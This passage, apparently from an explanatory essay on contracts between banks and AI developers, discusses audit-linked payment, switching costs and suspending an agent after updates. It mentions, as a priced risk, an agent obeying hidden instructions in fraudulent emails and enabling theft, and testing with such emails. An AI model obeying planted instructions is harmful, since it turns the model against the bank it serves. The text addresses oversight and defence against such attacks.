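Tying payment to an audit looks effective. Three such contracts would cover the $30,000 cost of the fix, whereas the developer would need 63 if it faced only capped damages. This is because the developer would lose $10,000 on each contract every year it failed the audit, while thefts are rare and the cap limits what it would pay for one.

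Economists have a more general argument for this, called the informativeness principle, which *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) attributes to Bengt Holmström's 1979 work. It holds roughly that a contract should tie pay to anything that gives extra evidence of effort. A year without a theft is very weak evidence that the developer did its job. A test with a thousand fraudulent emails is much better evidence, if the auditor chooses new emails each time and the developer doesn't choose the auditor.

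A right to retest gives the bank information, but it affects the developer only if failure has a consequence. The obvious one is losing the customer. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models how switching costs weaken a deployer's position. If δ is the share of a loss that the deployer could recover and s measures the cost of switching, the share it can effectively recover is:

δ ÷ (1 + s)

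With δ at 60% and s at 2, the effective share is only 20%. These values are illustrative, and the formula is an assumption of the model that nobody has measured in real contracts. The formula does capture a common difficulty: a developer can ignore a customer's threat to leave if the customer would lose more by leaving than by staying. A vendor can make its threat more believable by keeping a second model tested and ready.

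Suspension is quick, and it works even against a firm that has no money to pay damages. But the bank has to be willing to do without the agent. At the usual level of risk, a week of use costs the bank about $3,850 in expected losses ($200,000 ÷ 52). If the agent saves more than that in staff time, the bank will keep using it. If an update makes the model fifty times more likely to obey a hidden instruction, and the risk of theft rises in proportion, the expected loss becomes about $192,000 a week and suspension is clearly worthwhile.

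A narrower suspension would cost the bank less, so the bank would be more willing to use it. After each model update, the agent could run with reduced permissions until the new version passed the agreed test. Routine invoices would still go through, and the vendor would have a reason to press the developer for early access to updates.
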